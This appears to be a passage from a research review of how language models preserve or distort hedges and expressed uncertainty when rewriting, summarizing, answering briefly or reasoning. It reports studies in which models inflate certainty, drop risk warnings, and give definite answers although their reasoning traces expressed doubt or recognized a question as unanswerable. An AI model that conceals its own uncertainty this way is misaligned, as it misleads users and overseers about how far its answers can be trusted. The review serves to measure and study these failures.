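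Averages are more dependable than individual ratings. The study collected 2,580 ratings, or about eleven per pair. If 0.25 is taken as the reliability of one rater, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of eleven:

(11 × 0.25) / (1 + 10 × 0.25) ≈ 0.79

Belem and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. People scored 0.34 on average, and the judge scored 0.47. The best trained estimator scored about 0.16 lower than the judge.

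These results support using the judge in place of one more human rater to compare models or tasks across hundreds of texts, but not relying on its verdict about a single rewrite. They also do not establish how large a difference should count as a change. In one news-writing task, the share of altered texts falls from 44–75%, depending on the model, to 4–16% if only "clearly" verdicts are counted.

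Kendall's tau also doesn't show whether the judge is biased in one direction. It depends only on order, so a judge that rated every rewrite as slightly firmer than it was could still score well. The finding that models inflate certainty more often than they deflate it therefore needs other support. Belem and colleagues provide some by rescoring the same rewrites with a trained estimator, which found fewer changes overall but still more increases in certainty than decreases for most models.

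### Matching each hedge to its claim

A document may contain dozens of claims with different degrees of doubt, so comparing two documents as a whole is of limited use. Du and colleagues match each uncertainty cue with the diagnosis or finding it modifies. They use fixed rules so that the correct answers don't come from the same kind of program they are testing.

1. The program searches each sentence for about 90 cues, sorted into five levels: certainly absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("may represent"), indeterminate ("unclear") and merely under investigation ("rule out").
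2. It takes the neighbouring phrase as the target. Some cues, such as "no evidence of", come before their target, while others, such as "is indeterminate", come after it.
3. It splits lists, so "negative for PE or pneumonia" produces two pairs. (PE is pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung.)
4. It looks up the target in a standard medical vocabulary that gives different names for the same condition one code.
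5. It searches the model's output for the target, allowing for other forms of the name and other names with the same code, and compares the levels of doubt.

Two authors with medical backgrounds checked 891 pairs from 90 documents. On average, they judged 82% of the pairs correct. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

That check covers the first four steps, which extract pairs from the source. Du and colleagues report no comparable check of the fifth. The omission matters most for patient-friendly rewrites, which change the wording most. A rewrite might say "we can't be sure", which is not on the cue list. If the program looks only for listed cues, it will count this faithful rewording as hedge loss. The published results also don't account for every diagnosis that remains in the output. The four outcomes described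 earlier, from doubt kept to doubt removed, add up to only 84% to 93% of these diagnoses, depending on the model, task and prompt.

About 35% of the pairs are plain denials such as "no pneumonia", so the share of pairs that keep their level partly measures how well models preserve negation. The boundary between "probable" and "possible" is also unclear, because the paper's summary of the levels puts "suspicious for" under "probable" while its full list of cues puts it under "possible".

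### The blind reader

In Kwon's experiments on compressed notes, a language model reads the stored text without the source and judges whether it presents a given claim as established fact, presents it with some qualification or leaves it out. This method separates the loss of a hedge from the loss of the whole claim, and it allows for rewording. It also puts the model in a similar position to a later user who has only the stored note. But without the source, the method can't detect a change in the degree of doubt. If "an unconfirmed rumor" becomes "probably", the claim still counts as qualified.

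The JSON fault mentioned earlier shows how such a test can mislead. It counted doubt as lost when the reader listed two surviving cues. The experiments compared doubt written in labelled fields with doubt written in bracketed asides, and the fault affected bracketed asides more often, so it exaggerated the advantage of labelled fields. That advantage was 9.3 percentage points before the repair and 4.0 when Kwon reran the experiment. The software now accepts replies that list two cues and stores every answer in its original form. In the larger experiments that followed, 33 of 4,104 replies needed the more tolerant parser.

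Kwon checked the repaired reader in several ways. Rescoring 1,941 stored notes with a single judge model gave the same result 98% of the time, but all the models involved were versions of Claude and could share a bias. Kwon also labelled 50 notes by hand without knowing which format each had come from, and agreed with the reader on 43 of them, a kappa of 0.75. In five of the seven disagreements, Kwon had marked a claim as absent although its content was there. Replacing the reader's labels with Kwon's changed the estimated advantage by only 0.3 points, but with so few notes the 95% interval for that change ran from −15.9 to +16.0, wide enough to include an error as large as the effect itself. A word-based checker that uses no language model gave an effect in the same direction.

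### Why similarity and factuality scores miss hedge loss

Researchers often evaluate summaries with BERTScore, which pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. A hedge is usually one or two words, so losing it barely affects the average. For example, a model might delete "may" from "The opacity in the left lung may represent early pneumonia." If the other nine words match perfectly and the closest match for "may" has a similarity of 0.4, the source words average 0.94. The words in the rewrite all match perfectly, so they average 1, and the combined score is about 0.97.

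Du and colleagues obtained BERTScores between 82% and 86% in every condition they tested, but the share of surviving diagnoses that kept their original level of doubt ranged from 34% to 63%. They conclude that standard metrics fail to capture the problem. That is true of the score's absolute value, since a reader can't tell from a score of 82% that most of the surviving diagnoses have changed in their level of doubt. However, across the twelve combinations of model, task and prompt, BERTScore and the preservation of doubt have a correlation of about 0.93, probably because instructions that keep a rewrite close to its source improve both.

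Whole-sentence similarity scores can also miss a change in certainty. When Belem and colleagues had models edit only the certainty of a finding, the median similarity between the original and edited versions was still close to 1, the maximum.

In *FACTWASH*, Kwon argues that factuality metrics pass changes such as "may represent" to "represents" because they mainly check for invented content. A strict factuality check should do better, since the hedged wording doesn't support the unhedged claim. Kwon doesn't test a factuality metric on such changes directly, but does report a related failure. Asked whether each of 44 stored notes would mislead a later reader, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of the 20 notes that a human labeller had flagged, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 missed 10. In their explanations, the models often wrote that the note had preserved the "core fact". The wording of the question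 probably matters, since Belem and colleagues ask their judge about confidence directly.

The two kinds of check can also disagree in the opposite direction. Kwon ran the word-based checker on machine-written news summaries, and it rejected 37.5% of the sentences that all three human annotators had considered free of factual errors. One reason is that a news summary can reasonably drop "according to the AP", whereas a stored note that drops its source can't be checked later.

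Comparing a rewrite with its source also takes the source's certainty as the standard, even if the source overstates its case. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares claims in the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers with the evidence in the rest of each paper, and uses language models to score how far each claim is overstated. On 30 claims, these scores agreed with two human experts' ratings at an alpha of 0.62. If a summarizer adds a justified "may" to an overstated claim, this method should score the result as an improvement, while a pairwise judge would record it as certainty deflation.

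## What happens to hedges when a model must answer briefly?

No published study appears to have asked a model the same questions under several length limits and compared its wording with its internal confidence under each one. Measuring the effect of a limit would require this, because the limit acts while the model is writing. The closest studies either vary the length but count something other than hedges, or count hedges in only two formats. They suggest that short answers have room for hedges and that models mostly omit them for reasons other than lack of space. The evidence in this section concerns a model's doubt about its own answers, except for one study of investment warnings and one of false premises.

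Many tests of faithful expression impose a length limit. Eikema and colleagues asked for "a brief, one sentence long answer", in a prompt adapted from Yona and colleagues. The earlier finding that models wrote no hedges unless asked therefore comes from very short answers. When a second prompt kept the one-sentence limit but told models to hedge when uncertain, they did, so one sentence leaves enough room for a hedge. But these tests include no long answers, so they can't show whether the models would have hedged more with more space. The study by Sadi and colleagues has the same limitation because it asked for concise answers throughout.

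### The same facts in short and long answers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, asked models for the same facts through both long and short questions. A long question might ask for an introduction to *The Godfather* that covers its director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. Each matching short question asks for one of these facts. The benchmark has about 4,000 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones, covering people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases.

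1. Ask the model each short question five times, with settings that let its answers vary. If all five answers are wrong, the fact counts as unknown to the model. Otherwise it counts as known.
2. Ask the short and long questions again, with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything the model is unsure of.
3. Have GPT-4o label each fact in the answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

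The most relevant result is the unknown-to-uncertain rate:

UUR = unknown facts marked as uncertain / all unknown facts

| Model | UUR in long answers | UUR in short answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.9% | 5.4% |
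| Qwen2 7B | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 2.8% | 4.8% |

Even when instructed to express uncertainty, every model did so for fewer than 10% of the facts it didn't know. The rate was higher in short answers for eight of the ten models, though some of the differences are tiny, so shorter answers are not always less hedged. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and the rates themselves may not apply to current models.

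The comparison also changes more than length, because a long question asks for several facts at once, and neither format sets a word limit. The known/unknown test depends on whether the answers are true, so it doesn't measure internal confidence. A fact counts as unknown even if the model gives the same wrong answer all five times, and as known even if the model is right only once in five, when a hedge would be appropriate.

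Short answers contained more hedges on unknown facts, but their hedges were less selective. In five of the six open models, unknown facts made up 37% to 58% of the facts marked as uncertain in long answers, but only 22% to 31% in short ones. (The short-answer figures for the four closed models are too low to be consistent with the paper's other results.) Some hedges on "known" facts may be justified, because the threshold for counting a fact as known is low.

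Prompting had a much larger effect on short answers than on long ones. When Yang and colleagues added ten example answers containing hedges, Llama 3 8B marked 86% of unknown facts as uncertain in short answers but only 12.5% in long ones. For Mistral 7B the figures were 58% and 7%. But the share of known facts that Llama stated correctly in short answers fell from 89% to 23%.

Training on long answers produced a better balance. Llama marked 41% of unknown facts as uncertain in long answers and 71% in short ones, and it stated 61% of known facts correctly in the short ones. Training only on short answers gave 13% and 39%. In these experiments, it was harder to get a model to hedge in long answers than in short ones.

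Yang and colleagues also tracked whether a model hedged the same fact in its short and long answers, but they describe the mismatches inconsistently. A figure caption defines "U-C" as uncertain in the short answer and certain in the long one, but the main text reverses this. The caption is more likely to be right, because the trained models mostly hedged more in short answers. The figure's percentages are also doubtful. The figure shows Llama hedging 40% of facts in both formats after training on short answers, but the other results imply that it hedged only about 11% of facts in its long answers.

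### Setting the length directly

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) comes closest to testing several length limits. Han trained a version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B to answer in a short, conversational style, then checked its investment guidance for standard warnings, for example that investors may lose their principal. These warnings are caveats about the investment and don't express the model's own doubt.

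With no length instruction, the original model gave 27.6% of the required warnings and the restyled one gave 6.1%. The restyled model also wrote much shorter answers to everyday questions, with a median of 152 characters against at least 1,329. To separate the effects of length and training, Han told both models to aim for 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The difference in warnings shrank from about 22 percentage points to between 3 and 5 at 400 and 800 characters, and was too small to distinguish from zero at 100 and 200. Han concludes that a length instruction alone is enough to reproduce most of the loss of warnings in the original model.

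The warnings did fit, however, when Han trained a further version of the model on answers that included them. This version beat the original by 60 to 82 points at every length, even 100 characters. At the 800-character target, it gave far more warnings than the original, with a median length of 620 characters compared with 1,062. The size of these differences is uncertain. Han used two pattern-matching programs to find the warnings, and the stricter one confirmed between 44% and 99% of the looser one's finds, depending on the version of the model. Han also could not confirm afterwards that each set of answers came from the intended version.

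Unlike an instruction to be brief, a mechanical cut-off can remove hedges that a model could have kept if it had planned for the space. For another part of the study, Han shortened 519 answers from a median of 1,076 characters to about 143 by keeping only their opening sentences. The share containing a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share containing a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%. The openings tended to commit to an answer, and the qualifications came later. Han also had a model write short answers that deliberately kept the hedges. These had a median of 153 characters, and 59.9% contained a hedge.

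*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) set limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words and measured which arguments the models included, a design that would also suit a study of hedging. Up to 200 words, the answers stayed close to the limit. At the 1,000-word limit, average length ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and this gap explained most of the difference in how many arguments the two models covered. A study of hedging would likewise have to compare answers of similar actual length, because a model that writes more might use more hedges without being more cautious.

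### When brevity changes the answer

A length limit can also change what the model answers, and therefore how much doubt the answer should express. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and selected the 115 on which small models had done better than large ones. It then gave these problems to seven models with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' median answer shrank from 197 tokens (pieces of words) to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40% to 67%. The small models' accuracy fell from 84% to 81%.

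Selection probably explains part of the improvement. Hakim chose problems on which the large models had done badly, so many other prompt changes might also have raised their scores. There was also no improvement on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, where the limit left the large models slightly further behind.

Hakim's results matter for research on hedging, although Hakim did not measure it. If a length limit changes which answers a model gives, or how consistently it gives them, a hedge that suits the long answer may not suit the short one. Researchers would need to repeat the sampling under each limit. Otherwise they would compare the wording of a short answer with the model's confidence in a different, longer one.

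Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found in *Phare* that brevity can also worsen answers to questions based on misinformation. The questions draw on satirical websites and misleading forum posts as well as reliable sources. One question is which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. In the example of a bad answer, a model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the two governments.

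Le Jeune and colleagues asked 17 models the questions under neutral instructions and under instructions such as "Answer the question briefly", using several versions of each type of instruction. Three LLM judges voted on whether each answer was right. Asking for brevity significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered their performance by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that asking for brevity may suppress the nuance or justification needed to reject false content.

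This test measures whether a model corrects a false premise, which is different from hedging. "Probably Italy" contains a hedge but still accepts the premise, while "No country has announced such a plan" rejects it without hedging. A correction also tends to need more words than a hedge. The drop in performance is good evidence that brevity can make models repeat falsehoods, but it doesn't show that brevity makes them hedge less.

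### From the reasoning to the final answer

Reasoning models can express doubt at length in their reasoning trace even if the final answer is short. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found acknowledgements of uncertainty in 25% to 85% of responses from reasoning models, depending on the model and test, and in 4% to 28% of responses from comparable models without reasoning training. Gani and colleagues found that part of this is routine hesitation. They also found that wording did not generally match confidence better towards the end of a trace. The match improved in QwQ-32B but worsened slightly in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

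Even so, hedges in a trace can help to predict errors. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, compare the number of hedges with the number of phrases that show the model checking its work, such as "let me check". Their hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR = h / (v + 1)

where h is the number of hedges in the trace and v the number of checking phrases. A trace with three hedges and two checking phrases scores 3/(2 + 1) = 1. With no checking phrases it would score 3. The idea is that checking may have settled the doubt. A program builds separate word lists for each model from 90 of its traces, since models express doubt in different words.

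Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedge, and 96.1% of those led to right answers, compared with roughly 80% of all traces. Over its full range, the ratio separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as the 0.74 from a standard method that samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Combining the ratio with a percentage confidence stated by the model raised the AUROC to 0.79. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, hedges in final answers reached only 0.56, though the models and questions were different.

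A trace can therefore contain useful evidence of doubt, but *SELFDOUBT* doesn't test whether the final answer's wording preserves it. Its results do hint at what happens when companies show users only a summary of the trace. No hedge appeared in 35% of summaries, compared with 18% of full traces. Summarizing may have removed hedges, but the summaries and full traces came from different models, and the share without hedges varied from 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ratio was only slightly less informative for summaries, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.77.

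In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning traces with final answers more directly. They gave models questions that have no definite answer, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the owner hasn't mentioned its weight. A model passed if it declined to answer definitively, by asking for information, saying it didn't know or adding a suitable caveat. Two models trained for reasoning did this 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing details and gave a definite final answer even when the trace had expressed uncertainty. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally made this problem worse.

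This is the clearest evidence that doubt in the trace can be missing from the answer, although both models are old and the LLM judge was right on only 88% of a hand-labelled sample. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can detect that a question is unanswerable and still answer it.

Shorter reasoning can even help models recognize when they can't answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), models identified missing information within about the first quarter of a reasoning trace, then kept going. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a reward for the right outcome and a penalty for reasoning past that point. The traces became 44% shorter on average, and the models' performance at declining unanswerable questions, which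 includes hedging, rose by 14.7%. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so practice at recognizing them may explain some of the gain. Still, the result counts against the idea that a model must write at length to express doubt.

Some doubts in a reasoning trace should disappear because the model has resolved them. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertain five small models were about each next word as they worked through mathematics and logic problems. Uncertainty tended to fall during a trace, and more steeply when the final answer was right. It also fell in traces with wrong answers, so a confident ending doesn't prove that the model had good reason to drop its earlier doubts.

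This makes it harder to measure internal confidence in the final answer. Once a reasoning trace settles on an answer, the model may give that answer a high probability whether or not it is right. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared two versions of a model that answers questions about images. Uncertainty in the answer's word probabilities detected errors with an AUROC of 0.90 in the version without a trace and 0.49, no better than guessing, in the version with one. By that measure, an unhedged answer would look faithful even if a fresh trace would reach a different one. A better test is to have the model reason from scratch several times and compare the final answers.

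Training can connect the trace to the answer more closely. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps. To make the training examples, Luo and colleagues checked the claims in each step against search results, then had GPT-5 remove or tone down the parts of the answer that relied on unreliable steps. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average score for factual accuracy and completeness on five benchmarks from 65.6 to 70.6. Removing a doubtful claim entirely causes claim loss, and the reader never learns that the model considered it. The labels reflect whether claims are true, so the method doesn't directly train the model to express its internal confidence.

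Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to follow its reasoning with an answer and a numerical confidence q. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its actual chance of being right. Ordinary training that rewards only correctness gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer.

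On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the new reward gave an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for correctness-only training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%. On six other datasets, the average error was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with correctness-only training. The untrained model's average was 0.40, so correctness-only training made calibration worse. A figure such as "60%" is no longer than a hedge, so it would fit in even a very short answer.

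## How often does rewriting change how certain a text sounds?

Language models often change how certain a text sounds when they rewrite it, though most of the changes are slight. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite single sentences. Depending on the model and task, the rewrites changed the certainty of 37.5% to 75.3% of scientific findings and 12.5% to 38.3% of radiology sentences, and most models raised it more often than they lowered it. These figures measure changes to the certainty expressed by the scientist or radiologist who wrote the source, not how sure the rewriting model was of the claim or how it would treat its own hedges.

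### Certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues call a noticeable change in either direction certainty distortion, or CD. For each of N rewrites, the pairwise judge described earlier gives a score s, which is positive if the rewrite sounds more certain than the source and negative if it sounds less certain. The upward and downward parts are simple shares:

CD↑ = (number of rewrites with s > 0) / N

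CD↓ = (number of rewrites with s < 0) / N

CD = CD↑ + CD↓

One of the scientific findings is that the happiness from having a child "may be" strongest the first time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's paraphrase changes "may be" to "is". This paraphrase counts towards CD↑ if the judge gives it a positive score. If four out of ten rewrites sound more certain than the original, two sound less certain and four sound equally certain, CD is 60% and the inflation-to-deflation ratio is 2.

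CD measures how often certainty changes, not by how much. The rates for news versions are far lower if only "clearly" verdicts count, but even then four of the five models inflated certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they deflated it.

### The sentences and the instructions

The science set has 397 one-sentence findings from research papers in fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. The radiology set has 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports written at a Boston hospital. Belem and colleagues used a trained certainty estimator to select 400 that sounded certain and 400 that sounded uncertain. In ordinary reports, a much larger share of sentences sound certain, so the radiology rates don't estimate how often a model would alter a typical sentence.

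For the findings, the models wrote a paraphrase and then a newspaper version, under a prompt that began with an instruction to imagine being a New York Times journalist. For the radiology sentences, they wrote a paraphrase and a version in simpler language.

Belem and colleagues suggest that models distort radiology text less because they have no prior knowledge of an individual patient, whereas a general scientific claim may resemble something in their training data. Differences in the prompts may also explain some of the gap between the two fields. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, which pushes models to replace the hedge too. The radiology paraphrase prompt had no such instruction, and the radiology simplification prompt included an instruction to preserve all clinical information.

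### Up or down?

On average across the five models, 39.7% of the news versions sounded more certain than the source and 24.6% sounded less certain. For plain paraphrases of the same findings, the figures were nearly equal, at 26.7% and 23.9%. The paper's ratio of 1.4 for paraphrases is higher than these figures imply, probably because it averages the models' separate ratios. The ratios below combine the two tasks in each field.

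| Model | Inflation-to-deflation ratio, science | Ratio, radiology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the ratios lie between 1.5 and 2. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama inflated and deflated science sentences about equally often. Llama was the only model to deflate radiology sentences more often than it inflated them, making 19.9% sound less certain and about 12% sound more certain.

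Llama's result depends on the evaluator. When Belem and colleagues rescored the radiology paraphrases with a trained estimator, it rated 11.8% of Llama's as more certain than the originals and only 1.2% as less certain. This doesn't settle which evaluator is right, because the estimator rated almost no radiology paraphrases from any model as less certain, and may be poor at detecting drops in certainty there. It also detected much less distortion overall, in 6% to 13% of radiology paraphrases and 25% to 36% of science paraphrases.

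The lowest radiology rates, such as 12.5%, need particular caution because an early version of the judge reported a change in 13 out of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain. The rates of 50% and above in science are far too high to be explained by false alarms at that rate.

### Floors and ceilings

A sentence that already sounds completely certain can only become less certain, while a very doubtful one can hardly become more doubtful. If a test set contained mostly doubtful sentences, even a model that changed certainty at random would therefore appear to inflate it.

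Belem and colleagues addressed this by ranking the source sentences and comparing the two ends of the ranking. They had the judge compare many pairs of source sentences, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of pairwise contests into a ranking. Each sentence i gets a strength λ_i, and the chance that it sounds more certain than sentence j is

P(i beats j) = λ_i / (λ_i + θ√(λ_i λ_j))

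The parameter θ, which is at least 1, allows for ties. With θ = 1, a sentence of strength 9 beats one of strength 1 with probability 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. For science, this gave 100 low-certainty findings, 197 in the middle and 100 high-certainty ones. A model with no bias in either direction should then raise the certainty of findings in the low group about as often as it lowers the certainty of those in the high group.

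Most models inflated the certainty of uncertain sentences more often than they deflated that of certain ones. In science, all except GPT-5.4 nano inflated 50% to 75% of the uncertain sentences, while the models deflated 20% to 50% of the certain ones. In radiology, they generally inflated 25% to 30% of the uncertain sentences and deflated fewer than 16% of the certain ones. Llama was the exception in both fields, deflating certain sentences at least as often as it inflated uncertain ones.

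Groups of equal size can still differ in how far their sentences can shift in certainty. In the radiology examples that Belem and colleagues print, the high group has strengths of about 5 to 8, the middle group 0.1 to 1.3, and the low group less than 0.005. The doubtful sentences are much further from the middle than the certain ones. A model that moved every sentence towards an average level of certainty would therefore change the doubtful ones more, and the judge would detect more of those changes.

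That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also inflated about 20% of the scientific findings that were already in the high group. In one case, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

### Compared with journalists

Science journalists also drop hedges, so models may have learned to do this from them. Each of the 397 findings came with a sentence from a real news story about the same result, and Belem and colleagues ran the judge on those pairs too. It detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of the journalists' sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news versions.

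Belem and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a controlled comparison. The journalists were writing whole articles, could draw on the rest of the paper or an interview, and had editors, while the models saw one sentence and had to produce one. The selection of pairs may also have favoured the journalists. Belem and colleagues kept only findings whose news sentence had scored at least 4 out of 5 for matching the information in the original, so a badly overstated news sentence might have scored lower and been excluded. A fair test would give people and models the same sentence and instructions.

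### Larger models

Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models from three of the companies. The table gives the share of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the source. The "less certain" figures are the published totals minus the published increases.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
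|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

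Larger models preserved the original certainty better only in some cases. The larger Claude models changed the certainty of fewer news sentences (55.7% for Opus, compared with 74.8% for Haiku), but all three Claude models had similar rates on radiology. The largest GPT model did no better than the smallest on news.

The direction of the changes varied more than the paper's main conclusion suggests. GPT-5.4 made news sentences less certain twice as often as it made them more certain, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also lowered certainty more often than it raised it on radiology. Most of these models do generally tend to inflate certainty, but someone choosing a model for a particular job would need to test it on that job.

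### Rewriting the rewrite

Text may pass through a model several times, for example when one program summarizes a document and another polishes the summary. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output for five rounds and comparing each version with the original.

In the science texts, most of the distortion appeared in the first round and the rates then levelled off, but in the radiology texts inflation kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 inflated 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. The share of deflated sentences stayed roughly flat for all the models. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). In later versions the effusions "may be present" and finally "are present".

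The share of inflated sentences grew more slowly than simple compounding would produce. If each round had inflated 20% of the sentences not yet inflated, and none had reverted, 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) would have been inflated after five rounds. The share actually rose from 20% after the first round to 40% after the fifth, so each of the four later rounds inflated a net of only about 7% of the remaining sentences. The sentences most prone to inflation probably changed in the first round.

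Few inflated radiology sentences later reverted. Deflated ones were less stable, and more often ended up sounding firmer than the original. The radiology sources had 4.84 uncertainty markers per hundred words, about three times as many as the scientific findings. Belem and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that this left more for later rounds to weaken. The judge's scores had shifted towards greater certainty by the fifth round in all the tasks, so the plateau on science does not mean that nothing changed after the first round. A count of altered sentences can miss such shifts.

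Earlier studies of repeated rewriting mostly tracked properties other than certainty. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models and measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, looking for "attractors", states towards which texts drift whatever their starting point. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate documents out of English and back a hundred times. In one chain through Thai, a news item about a lorry driver fined for losing his load became one about a small car that received compensation after an explosion. When Llama 3.1 8B translated news articles, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French.

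Methods that help preserve facts don't always help preserve certainty. Mohamed and colleagues found that reducing the randomness in a model's choice of words limited factual distortion. When Belem and colleagues removed that randomness altogether, certainty distortion increased for the scientific findings, and most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tracked which pieces of information, including hedges, survived as AI systems retold a text to one another. About two-thirds were lost within twenty rounds. Places, organizations and key people tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and qualifiers disappeared quickly. This measure doesn't show whether a hedge disappeared alone or along with its claim. The study also raises the possibility that texts approach the same level of confidence, a "default certainty", however doubtful they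 were at the start. The radiology chains would fit a fairly high default, because even sentences that first became less certain often ended up more certain than the source.

Results from chains also depend on the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which fifteen AI agents passed on a message with an instruction to be accurate. Without that instruction, the message drifted from the original significantly faster. The prompts in Belem and colleagues' main tests asked for a paraphrase and did not mention certainty, so their chains show what happens when the model isn't asked to preserve it.

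### Whole abstracts and reports

Because people more often give a model a whole document than a single sentence, Belem and colleagues also tested models on 500 research abstracts and the findings sections of 800 radiology reports, each with at least one uncertain sentence. All the abstracts were from 2020, so people had probably written them. The models paraphrased each abstract and summarized it in one sentence. They also paraphrased each report and explained it in plain language for a patient.

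The models changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of matched claims in abstracts and 2.0% to 5.0% of matched sentences in reports. These rates are lower than those for single sentences, partly because most sentences in a full report are plain observations. The rates also exclude claims that were lost in rewriting.

In abstracts, increases in certainty were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases, a stronger upward tendency than in single findings. In reports, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 4.6. Nobody has independently checked the judge's ratings of whole documents, and the highest ratio is especially sensitive to rating errors. It comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which made 21.0% of the claims in abstracts more certain and fewer than 2% less certain. Even a slight bias toward rating rewrites as more certain could cause the judge to miss a few decreases and raise such a ratio considerably.

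### Other models and other measures

No direct replication of these experiments appears to have been published, but several studies have used other methods to examine related changes, also in source texts. The newest models in the experiments date from the first half of 2026.

Ansari (2026), in *The Slop Paradox*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports and counted hedges with 18 search patterns. In one task the model put the reports into a standard format, and in another it turned them into teaching examples. The new versions were on average 4.6 and 3.7 times as long as the originals, yet in the 94 reports that originally contained hedges, the count fell by an average of 32.3% and 26.4%. A shortage of space can't explain that drop. But the patterns include "probable" and not "likely", so replacing "probable" with "likely" would count as a loss. The median loss was also zero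 in both tasks, so the averages reflect heavy losses in a minority of reports. Du and colleagues, who matched hedges to diagnoses, likewise found that among the hedged diagnoses that models kept, roughly two in five became definite statements.

Published writing has changed in the same direction. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after the spread of language models. It reports that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, a drop of 22.8%, with declines at both of the large conferences it checked separately. This is consistent with models removing hedges as they polish drafts. It could also reflect changes in who writes these papers or what they report, because the study compared different abstracts, not drafts with their edited versions.

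Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models significantly altered the meaning of human essays even when told to make only grammatical edits. They measured changes in overall meaning rather than in certainty. In a separate experiment, heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Taking no side is different from hedging, but the result shows that models can also make writing less committed.

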